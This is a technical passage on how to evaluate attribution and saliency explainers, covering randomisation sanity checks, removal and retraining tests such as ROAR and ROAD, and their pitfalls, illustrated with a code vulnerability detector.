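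The choice of baseline changes the total of the token scores. Suppose a detector's score for "vulnerable" is 0.9 on a function, 0.3 on a row of padding and 0.7 on a row of zeros. The token scores will add up to 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 with the padding baseline and 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 with the zero baseline.

With two classes, one must also choose which output to explain. A token might raise the scores for "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable" by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, but an attribution for the "vulnerable" score alone would still give it credit. In 2016 Shrikumar and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting the average weight across classes. With two classes, explaining the difference between the two scores has the same effect.

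Token scores rank the tokens but provide no natural cut-off between the important ones and the rest. *WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) applied Integrated Gradients to a model that predicts the names of Java methods. For one Java method, the five highest scores were 0.13, 0.081, 0.073, 0.042 and 0.0092.

If line $l$ has tokens with scores $r_{l,1}, \dots, r_{l,N_l}$, the line's score is either the signed sum $\sum_i r_{l,i}$ or the absolute sum $\sum_i |r_{l,i}|$. For example, if `strlen` scores +0.6, `sizeof` scores −0.5 and the other tokens score 0 in the length check from the safe version of `save_name`, the line's signed sum is 0.1 and its absolute sum is 1.1. A neighbouring line with a single token at +0.3 ranks above it by signed sum and below it by absolute sum.

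The signed sum gives the line's net push towards "vulnerable" and keeps the total that completeness guarantees. The absolute sum shows how much the line matters in either direction, so a line can rank first because it makes the code look safe. Pintore and colleagues tried both when they compared highlighted lines with recorded flaws, and got very similar results. Those results are averages over many functions, so the ranking within a single function could still differ between the two sums. They also cut every function off at 510 tokens, and 426 of the roughly one thousand vulnerable functions in their test set were longer than that. The lines after the cut never reach the network, so no explainer can score them.

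## Whether the map depends on the trained weights

A gradient-based map may not reflect what the network learned in training, even though every gradient-based formula contains the network's weights. The formulas also contain the input, and some explainers discard part of the signal as it passes back through the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing this by destroying what the network has learned, drawing the map again and seeing whether it changes. The paper's two randomisation tests are now the usual check on premise 1, though critics have found several problems with them.

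### Random weights and shuffled labels

One test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and computes a new map after each step. It then measures the similarity $\rho(e, \hat{e}_l)$ between the original map $e$ and the map $\hat{e}_l$ produced after randomising every layer from the output down to layer $l$. If the similarity stays high at every step, the map hardly depends on the trained weights. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained, and got matching results.

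The other test trains a second network of the same design on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained each such network until it fitted more than 95 per cent of its training examples. It can do this only by memorising them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. Its weights are not random, so this test checks more narrowly whether the map depends on the relationship between inputs and labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

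Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, in 17 stages. They also used small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothes). They compared maps using the Spearman rank correlation, which measures how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels, and calculated it with both signed and absolute scores. For photographs they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch, and a measure based on the directions of edges. All of these measures were close to 0 when they compared real maps with random noise.

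| Explainer | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Outline stays, signs change | Outline stays, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but the digit still stands out |

Guided Grad-CAM, which includes guided backpropagation, also failed the weight test. For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same picture whether the weights were trained or entirely random, so a radiologist would have had no reason to find one picture more convincing than the other.

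### Why some maps survive

Guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals at each ReLU. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed this rule and the older deconvolutional network in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They concluded that both methods partly reconstruct the input image, and that this reconstruction is unrelated to the network's decision.

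An untrained network can produce outlines even without a modified backward pass. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The slope at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are switched on. In a uniform region of the image, they are all on or all off, so every pixel there has the same slope. Across an edge, some are on and others off, and the slope changes. The outline therefore appears even if the filter's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

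Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, give a different reason why many modified rules fail, which they call convergence. Suppose each layer has two units and the rule passes back only positive shares, with two thirds of each unit's relevance going to the unit directly below and one third to that unit's neighbour. If the top layer starts with (1, 0), the next two layers get (0.67, 0.33) and (0.56, 0.44), and after five layers the values are (0.502, 0.498). Starting with (0, 1) gives the same numbers in reverse, so after five layers it hardly matters which unit started with the relevance. Randomising the upper layers changes only the starting values, so the map at the bottom barely changes.

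If the shares can be negative, the difference persists. With shares of 2 and −1, which also add up to 1, the start (1, 0) becomes (2, −1) and then (5, −4), while (0, 1) becomes (−1, 2) and then (−4, 5). Sixt and colleagues find that convergence can arise only when a method modifies backpropagation. Methods that use the true gradient, or only run the network on altered inputs, don't have this problem.

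Neither theory has settled the question. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) objects that the earlier accounts describe known behaviour but predict nothing new. It proposes that these maps represent the input information that the network uses, rather than a score for each part of the input. It also points out that people have successfully used modified backpropagation to find spurious correlations, which would be odd if the maps were unrelated to the network.

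### Zeros in the input

Gradient times input can resemble the input simply because it multiplies each input value by the gradient at that value. For the input (0, 0, 1, 1), the first two values of the map are zero whether the network is trained or random.

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 3 | −2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Gradient times input, trained | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
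| Gradient, random network | −1 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Gradient times input, random | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 1.2 |

The trained network is most sensitive to parts 1 and 2, but they are blank in its map, as they are in every other network's map. If we ignore the signs, parts 3 and 4 always rank above parts 1 and 2. Barring other ties, the rank correlation between the trained network's map and a random network's map can only be 1 or 0.78, depending on whether parts 3 and 4 swap places. With the signs included, the correlation is −1 in this example, but it can range from −1 to 1 and averages 0 over many random networks.

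Adebayo and colleagues found the same split in real networks. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation of signed scores fell to about 0 almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, while the correlation of absolute values stayed high and a person could still make out the bird in the photograph. When they multiplied an image by random numbers instead of a gradient, the structure of the image still dominated the result. Sundararajan and Taly replied in a 2018 note that Integrated Gradients passes if the test uses signed scores, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The reply is correct about the numbers, but it does not help a reader whose heat map shows only absolute values, because the outline would be there without any training.

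Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured how much of the resemblance comes from the multiplication by running Integrated Gradients on an Inception network with and without the factor $x_i - x'_i$. Without it, the SSIM between the original and randomised maps fell to almost half, and the maps began to look random from the third layer onwards. The researchers recommend always comparing the two versions.

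They also trained BERT, a transformer language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative, then randomised its weights from the top layer down. The median similarity between the token scores before and after randomisation was close to 0, with or without the factor. They attribute this to summing over each token's embedding, where positive and negative entries tend to cancel, and to embeddings having no visible pattern. Shuffling the labels also changed the token scores. The main results come from single examples, with a repeat on ten, so they are suggestive at best.

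None of these experiments used a program classifier, but BERT is the nearest case, since a transformer-based vulnerability detector also scores tokens by summing over embeddings. The result may not carry over to scores for whole lines. If a detector with random weights gives tokens scores with an average absolute value of 1, the absolute scores sum to about 12 for a 12-token line and about 4 for a 4-token line. Long lines will therefore tend to rank first both before and after randomisation, just as parts 3 and 4 did, so a test on a detector that ranks lines by these sums should also compare the token scores.

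### When a random network should give a similar map

A similar map after randomisation counts against the explainer only if the two networks respond to different things. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the original tasks often fail this condition. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit too, and a map that highlights it would then be correct for both networks.

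They therefore designed tasks in which the trained network has to ignore part of what is there:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whether an image was complete.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Both reached 99 per cent accuracy.
- They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one fixed group of classes, which included espresso. It reached about 77 per cent.

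On all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. In the espresso example, the random network's map covered both photographs, while the trained network's map covered only the espresso. The plain gradient did equally well, and Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer either method.

This is good evidence against the strong claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network, since an edge detector would have outlined the baboon every time. It is less useful to someone applying the method to an ordinary photograph with one object in the middle, because the maps for trained and random networks still look the same there. Yona and Greenfeld also judged these maps by eye, on a handful of examples.

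Binder and colleagues raise a related problem with randomising from the top. The network is still partly trained while its lower layers keep their weights. It can be written as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the untouched lower part and $g$ is the randomised upper part. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map must leave that pixel blank both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, the surface of a lake and the grass on a golf course scored low both before and after.

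Parts of the input that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to stay important. Binder and colleagues prove this for a single unit with random weights. Their result compares two equal-sized groups of inputs to the unit, where every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. When the large group's total contribution is positive, the small group's contribution exceeds it at most about 3 per cent of the time. Skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged and are common in networks such as ResNet, add to the effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers in a ResNet, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated. A faithful explainer should show that little had changed, but it would score worse on the test for doing so.

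These arguments apply to partial randomisation, so they do not cover the bone-age maps, for which Adebayo and colleagues had randomised every layer. However, a fully random network can still respond to the same bright bones as a trained one.

### Noise gets a good mark

The similarity measures have a flaw of their own. For a patch of map $A$ and the same patch of map $B$, SSIM includes the factor

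$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the scores in each patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the two patches are unrelated noise, the covariance is about 0 and the factor is tiny. An explainer that ignored the network and returned fresh random numbers every time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Binder and colleagues point out that gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which may be one reason why the plain gradient does so well.

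Binder and his co-authors noticed the problem with the weight-randomisation test because guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP, which do badly on it, beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients in a removal test. Several of them, including Binder, had helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their argument about noise does not depend on that. They accept that randomising the weights should change the map, but advise using the test only to establish whether it does, and never to rank explainers that pass.

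Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, and randomises layers from the bottom up. As expected, the gradient methods looked worse after this change, while guided backpropagation and an LRP rule that keeps only positive contributions hardly changed. The largest difference in SSIM between any two explainers shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Most of the gap remained, so the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of it.

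Efficient MPRT does away with comparing two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of a map into bins and calculates the entropy $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$. Entropy is low when most scores fall into one bin and high when they spread evenly. The result is the relative rise after randomising the whole network:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

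For example, if one of two bins holds 90 per cent of the scores before randomisation and 50 per cent after it, the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 and $q$ is about 1.1. Hedström and colleagues expect $q$ to be positive for a faithful explainer, because a random network has nothing definite to explain.

They compared ten explainers on four combinations of network and dataset. No explainer was best on all four, and none reached the entropy of a purely random map even when the whole network was random. A weakness of the new measure is that it ignores where the scores are, so rearranging the pixels of a map does not affect it. If randomisation moved all the colour from the cat to the wall but left the mix of high and low scores the same, $q$ would be 0.

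### What a pass is worth

Recent papers draw different conclusions from the same test. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that its maps change as more layers become random, and concludes that its explainer is sensitive to the model's parameters. The test can show this. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the same procedure and takes the low similarity to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That does not follow, because random noise would have given a similarity at least as low.

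Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, distinguish more carefully between what different tests can show. They use weight randomisation to check that their Grad-CAM maps depend on what the network learned, and a removal test to check whether the highlighted pixels matter. They conclude that the network's predictions follow the signing hand, a claim that has to rest mostly on the removal test.

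Guided backpropagation has stayed in use. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) compare it and other methods with their own. On VGG-16, with the layer chosen to suit the method, guided backpropagation scored 0.632 on a measure of how much of the map falls on the labelled object, against 0.554 for Integrated Gradients and 0.425 for a random map. A method that traces the outlines of objects would do well on this measure whatever the network had learned, so the result doesn't answer Adebayo and colleagues' objection.

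It can also be fairly easy to make a method pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input and LRP by comparing the scores for all the classes, instead of using only the chosen one, and setting some pixels to zero based on the comparison. Both methods pass with that change. The paper claims only that the change "possibly" improves the maps.

A map still has to depend on the weights. If two detectors respond to different parts of `save_name`, a faithful explainer has to give them different maps, and one that gives every detector the same map can't reveal anything about training. But the tests measure only whether a map changes, and a wrong map can change as much as a right one. Suppose an explainer computes Integrated Gradients for each line of `save_name` and then shifts every score down one line, moving the last score to the top. Its maps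 change with the weights exactly as much as the originals, so it passes whenever Integrated Gradients does, even though it puts the score for `strcpy` on the call to `log_entry`.

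## Whether the highlighted parts drive the output

Removal tests, which delete parts of the input and measure how the output changes, are the usual check on premise 2, that the highlighted parts drive the output. An explainer that shifts every score in `save_name` down one line can pass a randomisation test, but a removal test would expose the error. If the detector relies on `strcpy`, deleting the highlighted `log_entry` call will hardly change the score for "vulnerable", while deleting the pale `strcpy` line will lower it.

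Axioms can't replace the experiment, because a useless map can satisfy three reasonable ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) points out that if a map gives every pixel the same score, the scores can still add up to the right total, vary smoothly with the input and not depend on how the network's layers are arranged.

### Taking parts out and putting them back

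Let $x_{-k}$ be the input without its $k$ highest-scored parts, and let $x_{+k}$ be the baseline with only those $k$ parts put back. The deletion curve plots $f(x_{-k})$ as $k$ grows, and the insertion curve plots $f(x_{+k})$. For an input with $n$ parts, the usual summary is the average height of each curve:

$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x_{-k}), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x_{+k}).$$

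A good map should have a low deletion score, because the output falls as soon as the important parts are removed, and a high insertion score, because the output recovers as soon as they are restored.

Suppose a detector flags a function only if it contains both a small array, $x_1$, and a `strcpy` call, $x_2$, so that $f = x_1 x_2$. At (1, 1) the output is 1. Removing either token drops it to 0, so deletion cannot rank them. Keeping only one of them also gives 0, so insertion can't rank them either. That is fair enough, since neither matters more than the other. The trouble starts with a third token that the detector ignores, such as `log_entry`:

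| Order from highest score to lowest | Deletion score (low is good) | Insertion score (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| array, `strcpy`, `log_entry` | 0 | 0.67 |
| `strcpy`, array, `log_entry` | 0 | 0.67 |
| `strcpy`, `log_entry`, array | 0 | 0.33 |
| `log_entry`, `strcpy`, array | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The order `strcpy`, `log_entry`, array ranks an irrelevant call above a token required for detection. Its deletion score is still perfect, because removing `strcpy` alone brings the output to 0, but its insertion score reveals the mistake. For a detector that responds to either of two tokens, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, only the deletion score reveals the same mistake, which is a good reason to run both tests.

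Research on text often removes a whole set $r$ of top-scored words at once and reports two numbers, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, credit to a 2020 paper by DeYoung and colleagues:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r).$$

Here $x \setminus r$ is the input without the chosen words, and $f(r)$ is the output for those words alone. Comprehensiveness should be high, but sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, since it measures how much the output drops when all the other words are removed. If $r$ contains only `strcpy` and the detector requires both tokens, comprehensiveness is 1, the best possible score, and sufficiency is also 1, the worst possible. If either token alone is enough, both scores are 0. Together, the two measures therefore distinguish two rules that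 get identical scores from Integrated Gradients. Papers on code classifiers call measures of this kind fidelity, which is easy to confuse with faithfulness.

### Damage and missing information

All these formulas require running the network on an altered input. A detector trained on complete functions has never received one with a blank where `strcpy` should be, so the blanked function is off-distribution. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the cause may be the missing call or the function's difference from the training data.

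Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the effect of removing pixels on ResNet-50, a standard image network that classifies 76.68 per cent of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the task, and the original network's accuracy fell mainly because of the damage itself rather than the loss of information.

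Much lighter damage can have the same effect. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) shows photographs with randomly chosen pixels deleted, blurred or averaged. A person can still see most of the content, but the networks classify the photographs differently.

A removal test without retraining can make a bad map look good, because if almost any damage lowers the output, damage to the highlighted pixels will lower it too. Comparing the map with random removal helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because some patterns of removed pixels may disturb a network more than others, even when the number of pixels removed is the same.

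### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues concluded that the network has to learn that the filler carries no information. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scored 10 per cent of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a network of the same design from random weights on the damaged training images, then measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. Repeat the training five times and average.
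4. Do the same with 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels.

Accuracy should fall faster with a better explainer. Hooker and colleagues compared the explainers with two rankings that don't depend on the network, one random and one from an edge detector. They used ImageNet and two smaller collections, one of birds and one of food, and the comparison required 540 modified datasets.

The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal, at every level of removal and on all three datasets. None of them beat the edge detector. The same three methods had seemed to work when the model was not retrained. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than random removal, but two variants did much better. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance instead of their mean. Hooker and colleagues could not explain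 the improvement, though they noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the picture.

ROAR never tests the original network on the damaged images, so it doesn't quite show that the pixels Integrated Gradients scores highest matter less to that network than randomly chosen pixels, which would be a surprising result.

### What the data contain and what the network used

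Suppose a vulnerability detector relies on a shortcut, such as a programmer's indentation habits. A faithful map highlights the indentation. ROAR removes the indentation and trains a new detector, which learns to use `strcpy` instead and does just as well. Because accuracy doesn't fall, ROAR scores the map poorly, even though the map was right about the detector being deployed. Retraining shows whether the remaining data contain enough information for the task, but an auditor needs to know what the deployed network used.

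Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different one. They argue that if accuracy drops after pixels are removed, those pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not drop, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carried the same information. They hope to detect the second case by testing several levels of removal, since accuracy should fall sharply once the last copy of the information is removed. With indentation and `strcpy`, though, accuracy would fall sharply when `strcpy` was removed, and that drop would not show that the original detector had never used `strcpy`.

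Their own check on artificial data has the same weakness. Each example is a list of 16 numbers,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10},$$

where the label depends on whether $z$ is positive, and $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ are random noise. The fixed list $a$ is 0 except in its first four entries, so only those four carry any information about $z$. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and then removed the twelve "uninformative" entries first, as the worst possible explainer would. Without retraining, accuracy fell early. With retraining, it held until 75 per cent of the entries had gone, and they took this as evidence that ROAR recognises a bad ranking while the cheaper test does not.

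But the noise $\eta$ runs through all 16 entries and is much larger than the signal, so a good linear model has to subtract it. If $\varepsilon$ is independent for each entry, the best weights are proportional to

$$a - \frac{d \cdot a}{|d|^2 + 0.01}\, d,$$

which is generally not 0 where $a$ is 0. The original model used the twelve entries to estimate the noise, and removing them really did stop it from working. The early fall was a correct result about that model. After retraining, a new model could cancel the noise with the four entries that were left. So the two tests disagreed because they answered different questions, and on the question in premise 2 the test without retraining gave the better answer here.

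### Filling the gap

Another response is to keep the original network and make the altered images less unnatural. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, came to this approach through a different fault in ROAR, which is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the correct class. They imagine a task in which a network must classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, and ROAR paints over it. The retrained network can still classify the picture by which side has the painted patch, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the good map a poor score.

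They put this in terms of mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the pattern of removed pixels) and $x'$ the image after removal and filling. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, $I(C; x' \mid M)$ is the information the remaining pixels give about the class once the mask is known, the quantity the test is supposed to measure. $I(C; M)$ is the information the mask alone gives about the class. The last term would offset $I(C; M)$, but it falls to 0 if the filled image fully reveals the mask, as it does when every removed pixel has the same colour.

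On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values from the photographs. With masks from one explainer, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images. A ROAR result on such data may therefore depend very little on the values of the remaining pixels.

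Their remedy fills each gap from its surroundings. Every missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

If some neighbours are missing too, a program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. Adding a little random noise then keeps the network from detecting the pattern. With this filling, retraining hardly changed the ranking of eight explainers. The rank correlation between results with and without retraining was 0.84 when the highest-scored pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the lowest-scored were removed first. With a fixed colour, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.09. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the test ROAD (remove and debias). It takes less than 1 per cent of ROAR's computing time.

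The new filling also made the results depend less on the order in which pixels are removed. A good explainer should do well in both orders: removing the highest-scored pixels first should hurt the network, and removing the lowest-scored first should not. With a fixed colour and retraining, the two orders gave unrelated rankings of explainers, with a correlation of −0.01. Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad came last of four related methods in one order and first in the other. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. Rong and colleagues note that some inconsistency remains, and that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because an explainer could be better at finding irrelevant pixels than important ones.

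Another remaining problem is that ROAR and ROAD both favour blurry maps, as *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports. Blurring a finished map tends to improve its score, although it adds no information about the network. One likely reason is that a network can guess a single missing pixel from those around it, but not a large missing patch. This bias may have helped Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth by construction, in the ROAR experiment of *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019). Grad-CAM was among the best methods there on CIFAR-10, while Integrated Gradients did poorly despite the axioms it satisfies.

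Averaging the neighbours works for photographs because adjacent pixels are usually similar. In CIFAR-10, the correlation between direct neighbours is 0.89. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this restricts ROAD to images. In source code, averaging a semicolon and an opening bracket does not produce a plausible replacement for `strcpy`. A program file can be converted into an image, but its pixels still represent bytes, and a blend of neighbouring bytes could be a completely different instruction.

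### Different measures, different winners

Tomsett and colleagues tested the tests. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and compared four explainers, along with an edge detector, on all 10,000 test images. For their main measure they removed up to 100 pixels one after another and averaged the drop in output:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\,\Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x) - f(x_{-k}) \Big\rangle,$$

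where $L$ is the number of removals and the angle brackets mean an average over images. The name stands for "area over the perturbation curve". They calculated it with the highest-scored pixels removed first, when it should be large, and with the lowest-scored removed first, when it should be small.

The filler changed the winner. Gradient times input came first when they replaced pixels with the average colour, and SHAP came first when they used random colours. The order of removal changed the result even more. With the lowest-scored pixels removed first, the edge detector was among the two best methods and gradient times input came last. Tomsett and colleagues offer two explanations:

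- An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and painting these with another flat colour removes little information.
- Gradient times input and SHAP produce negative scores, so "lowest first" begins with the pixels that count most strongly against the class. These pixels can matter a lot.

Another measure, faithfulness, removes one pixel at a time and correlates the drop in output with the pixel's score. It averaged close to 0 for every explainer tested. It is also undefined for a detector that accepts either of two tokens when both are present, because removing any single token leaves the output unchanged.

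Rankings also varied from image to image. Krippendorff's $\alpha$ compares the disagreement observed between rankings with the disagreement expected by chance, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means random ones. People often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48, and that was with the edge detector included, which raised agreement because it ranked last so often. The explainer with the best average may therefore be a poor choice for a particular image or function. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and present their results as evidence that such measures can be unreliable, not that they always are.

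A better explainer might satisfy all the measures at once. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) put ten of the measures into a common notation. They prove that a single set of scores would be best on all ten, provided that a set exists in which the total score of any group of parts correlates as well as possible with the effect of removing that group. They then train a network to approximate such scores.

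The proviso can fail for ordinary programs. Suppose a function has two separate flaws, one made of tokens 1 and 2 and the other of tokens 3 and 4, and a detector flags the function if either pair is complete. Removing {1, 2} or {3, 4} leaves the warning in place, while removing {1, 3} or {2, 4} clears it. For token scores to rank these removals correctly, {1, 3} and {2, 4} would each need a higher total than {1, 2} and {3, 4}. No such scores exist, because {1, 3} and {2, 4} together contain the same four tokens as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, so their combined totals are equal.

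### Can the tests recognise a random map?

A removal test should perhaps at least score real maps above random ones. Cohen and colleagues checked this for three common kinds of damage on four image networks. They rescaled the explainers' results so that the worst got 0 and the best got 1, then measured the distance between the explainers' average and the result for random pixels. Filling with the average colour gave distances of 0.22 for ResNet-50, 0.10 for VGG and 0.07 for AlexNet. Deleting pixels gave distances between 0.18 and 0.32. Blurring gave larger distances on some networks, up to 0.43 on ResNet-50.

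Their alternative uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image program, to paint over the highest-scored patches with the class that the network considered second most likely. If the network's first choice is "cat" and its second is "dog", the program tries to turn the highlighted parts into a dog. The map earns a score only if the network then classifies the image as "dog", which rules out accidental changes to unrelated classes such as "jigsaw puzzle". The score also depends on whether a new map for "dog" highlights the repainted area or parts that already supported "dog". The distances from random rose to 0.49, 0.55 and 0.69 for ResNet-50, VGG and AlexNet. For the three convolutional networks, the older tests all ranked SmoothGrad first, but this one ranks Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient method, first.

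The repainted photographs look more natural, but repainting can add evidence as well as remove it. A convincing dog painted anywhere in the image is evidence for "dog". Cohen and colleagues stop at half of the image because beyond that the program often adds another object. The test also works on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which probably suits coarse maps like those from Grad-CAM. A larger distance from random is an improvement only if the explainers really are better than random, and Hooker and colleagues' results call that into question.

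The 22 participants in a user study strongly preferred the maps that scored better on the new test. Cohen and colleagues count this as evidence for both faithfulness and plausibility, but it can support only plausibility, for the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg gave.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found a similar problem in medicine. They tested seven explainers on a transformer that sorts MRI scans of the breast into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced a patch with a fixed brightness: a black darker than anything in the test scans, the lowest brightness in the scan itself, or a white brighter than anything in the test scans. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from taking any information from the patch, so it needs no filler. These are some of the deletion scores, for which lower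 is better:

| | Black | Lowest brightness | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, looks slightly worse than random with black patches but is clearly better with attention masking. Black patches in random places already lower the network's confidence so much that placing them according to a good map can't lower it much further. Poolpol and colleagues also stress that Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights with gradients, swap ranks depending on the filler. The differences between those two are well within the margins of error, so the stronger finding is that the gap to random collapses with black patches.

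Comparing a map for one class with a map that isn't specific to any class is also unfair. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its deletion score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than the 0.407 for a map built only from the last layer's attention weights. Grad-CAM's lead over attention maps therefore came from being computed for a specific class. The classifier was right on only 57 per cent of the test scans. The comparison is still valid, since a map can be faithful to a bad classifier, but the ranking may differ for a better one.

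Attention masking could also work for the transformers that process source code. It avoids having to choose a filler, but if a detector was trained only on complete functions, a function with a missing call is still outside its training data.

### Faithful with respect to what?

Madsen and colleagues, who work at Guide Labs, a developer of interpretable language models, build the choice of test into the definition. They call an attribution faithful with respect to a particular model, a family of interventions (a stated set of changes to the input or to the model's internal values) and a tolerance $\xi$. It has to meet two conditions:

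- **Agreement.** The scores predict how each intervention in the family changes the output, to within $\xi$. If $\Delta$ is the observed change and $\hat\Delta$ the predicted one, then $|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$.
- **Validity.** Training has prepared the model for these interventions, for example by including inputs with the same kind of gap.

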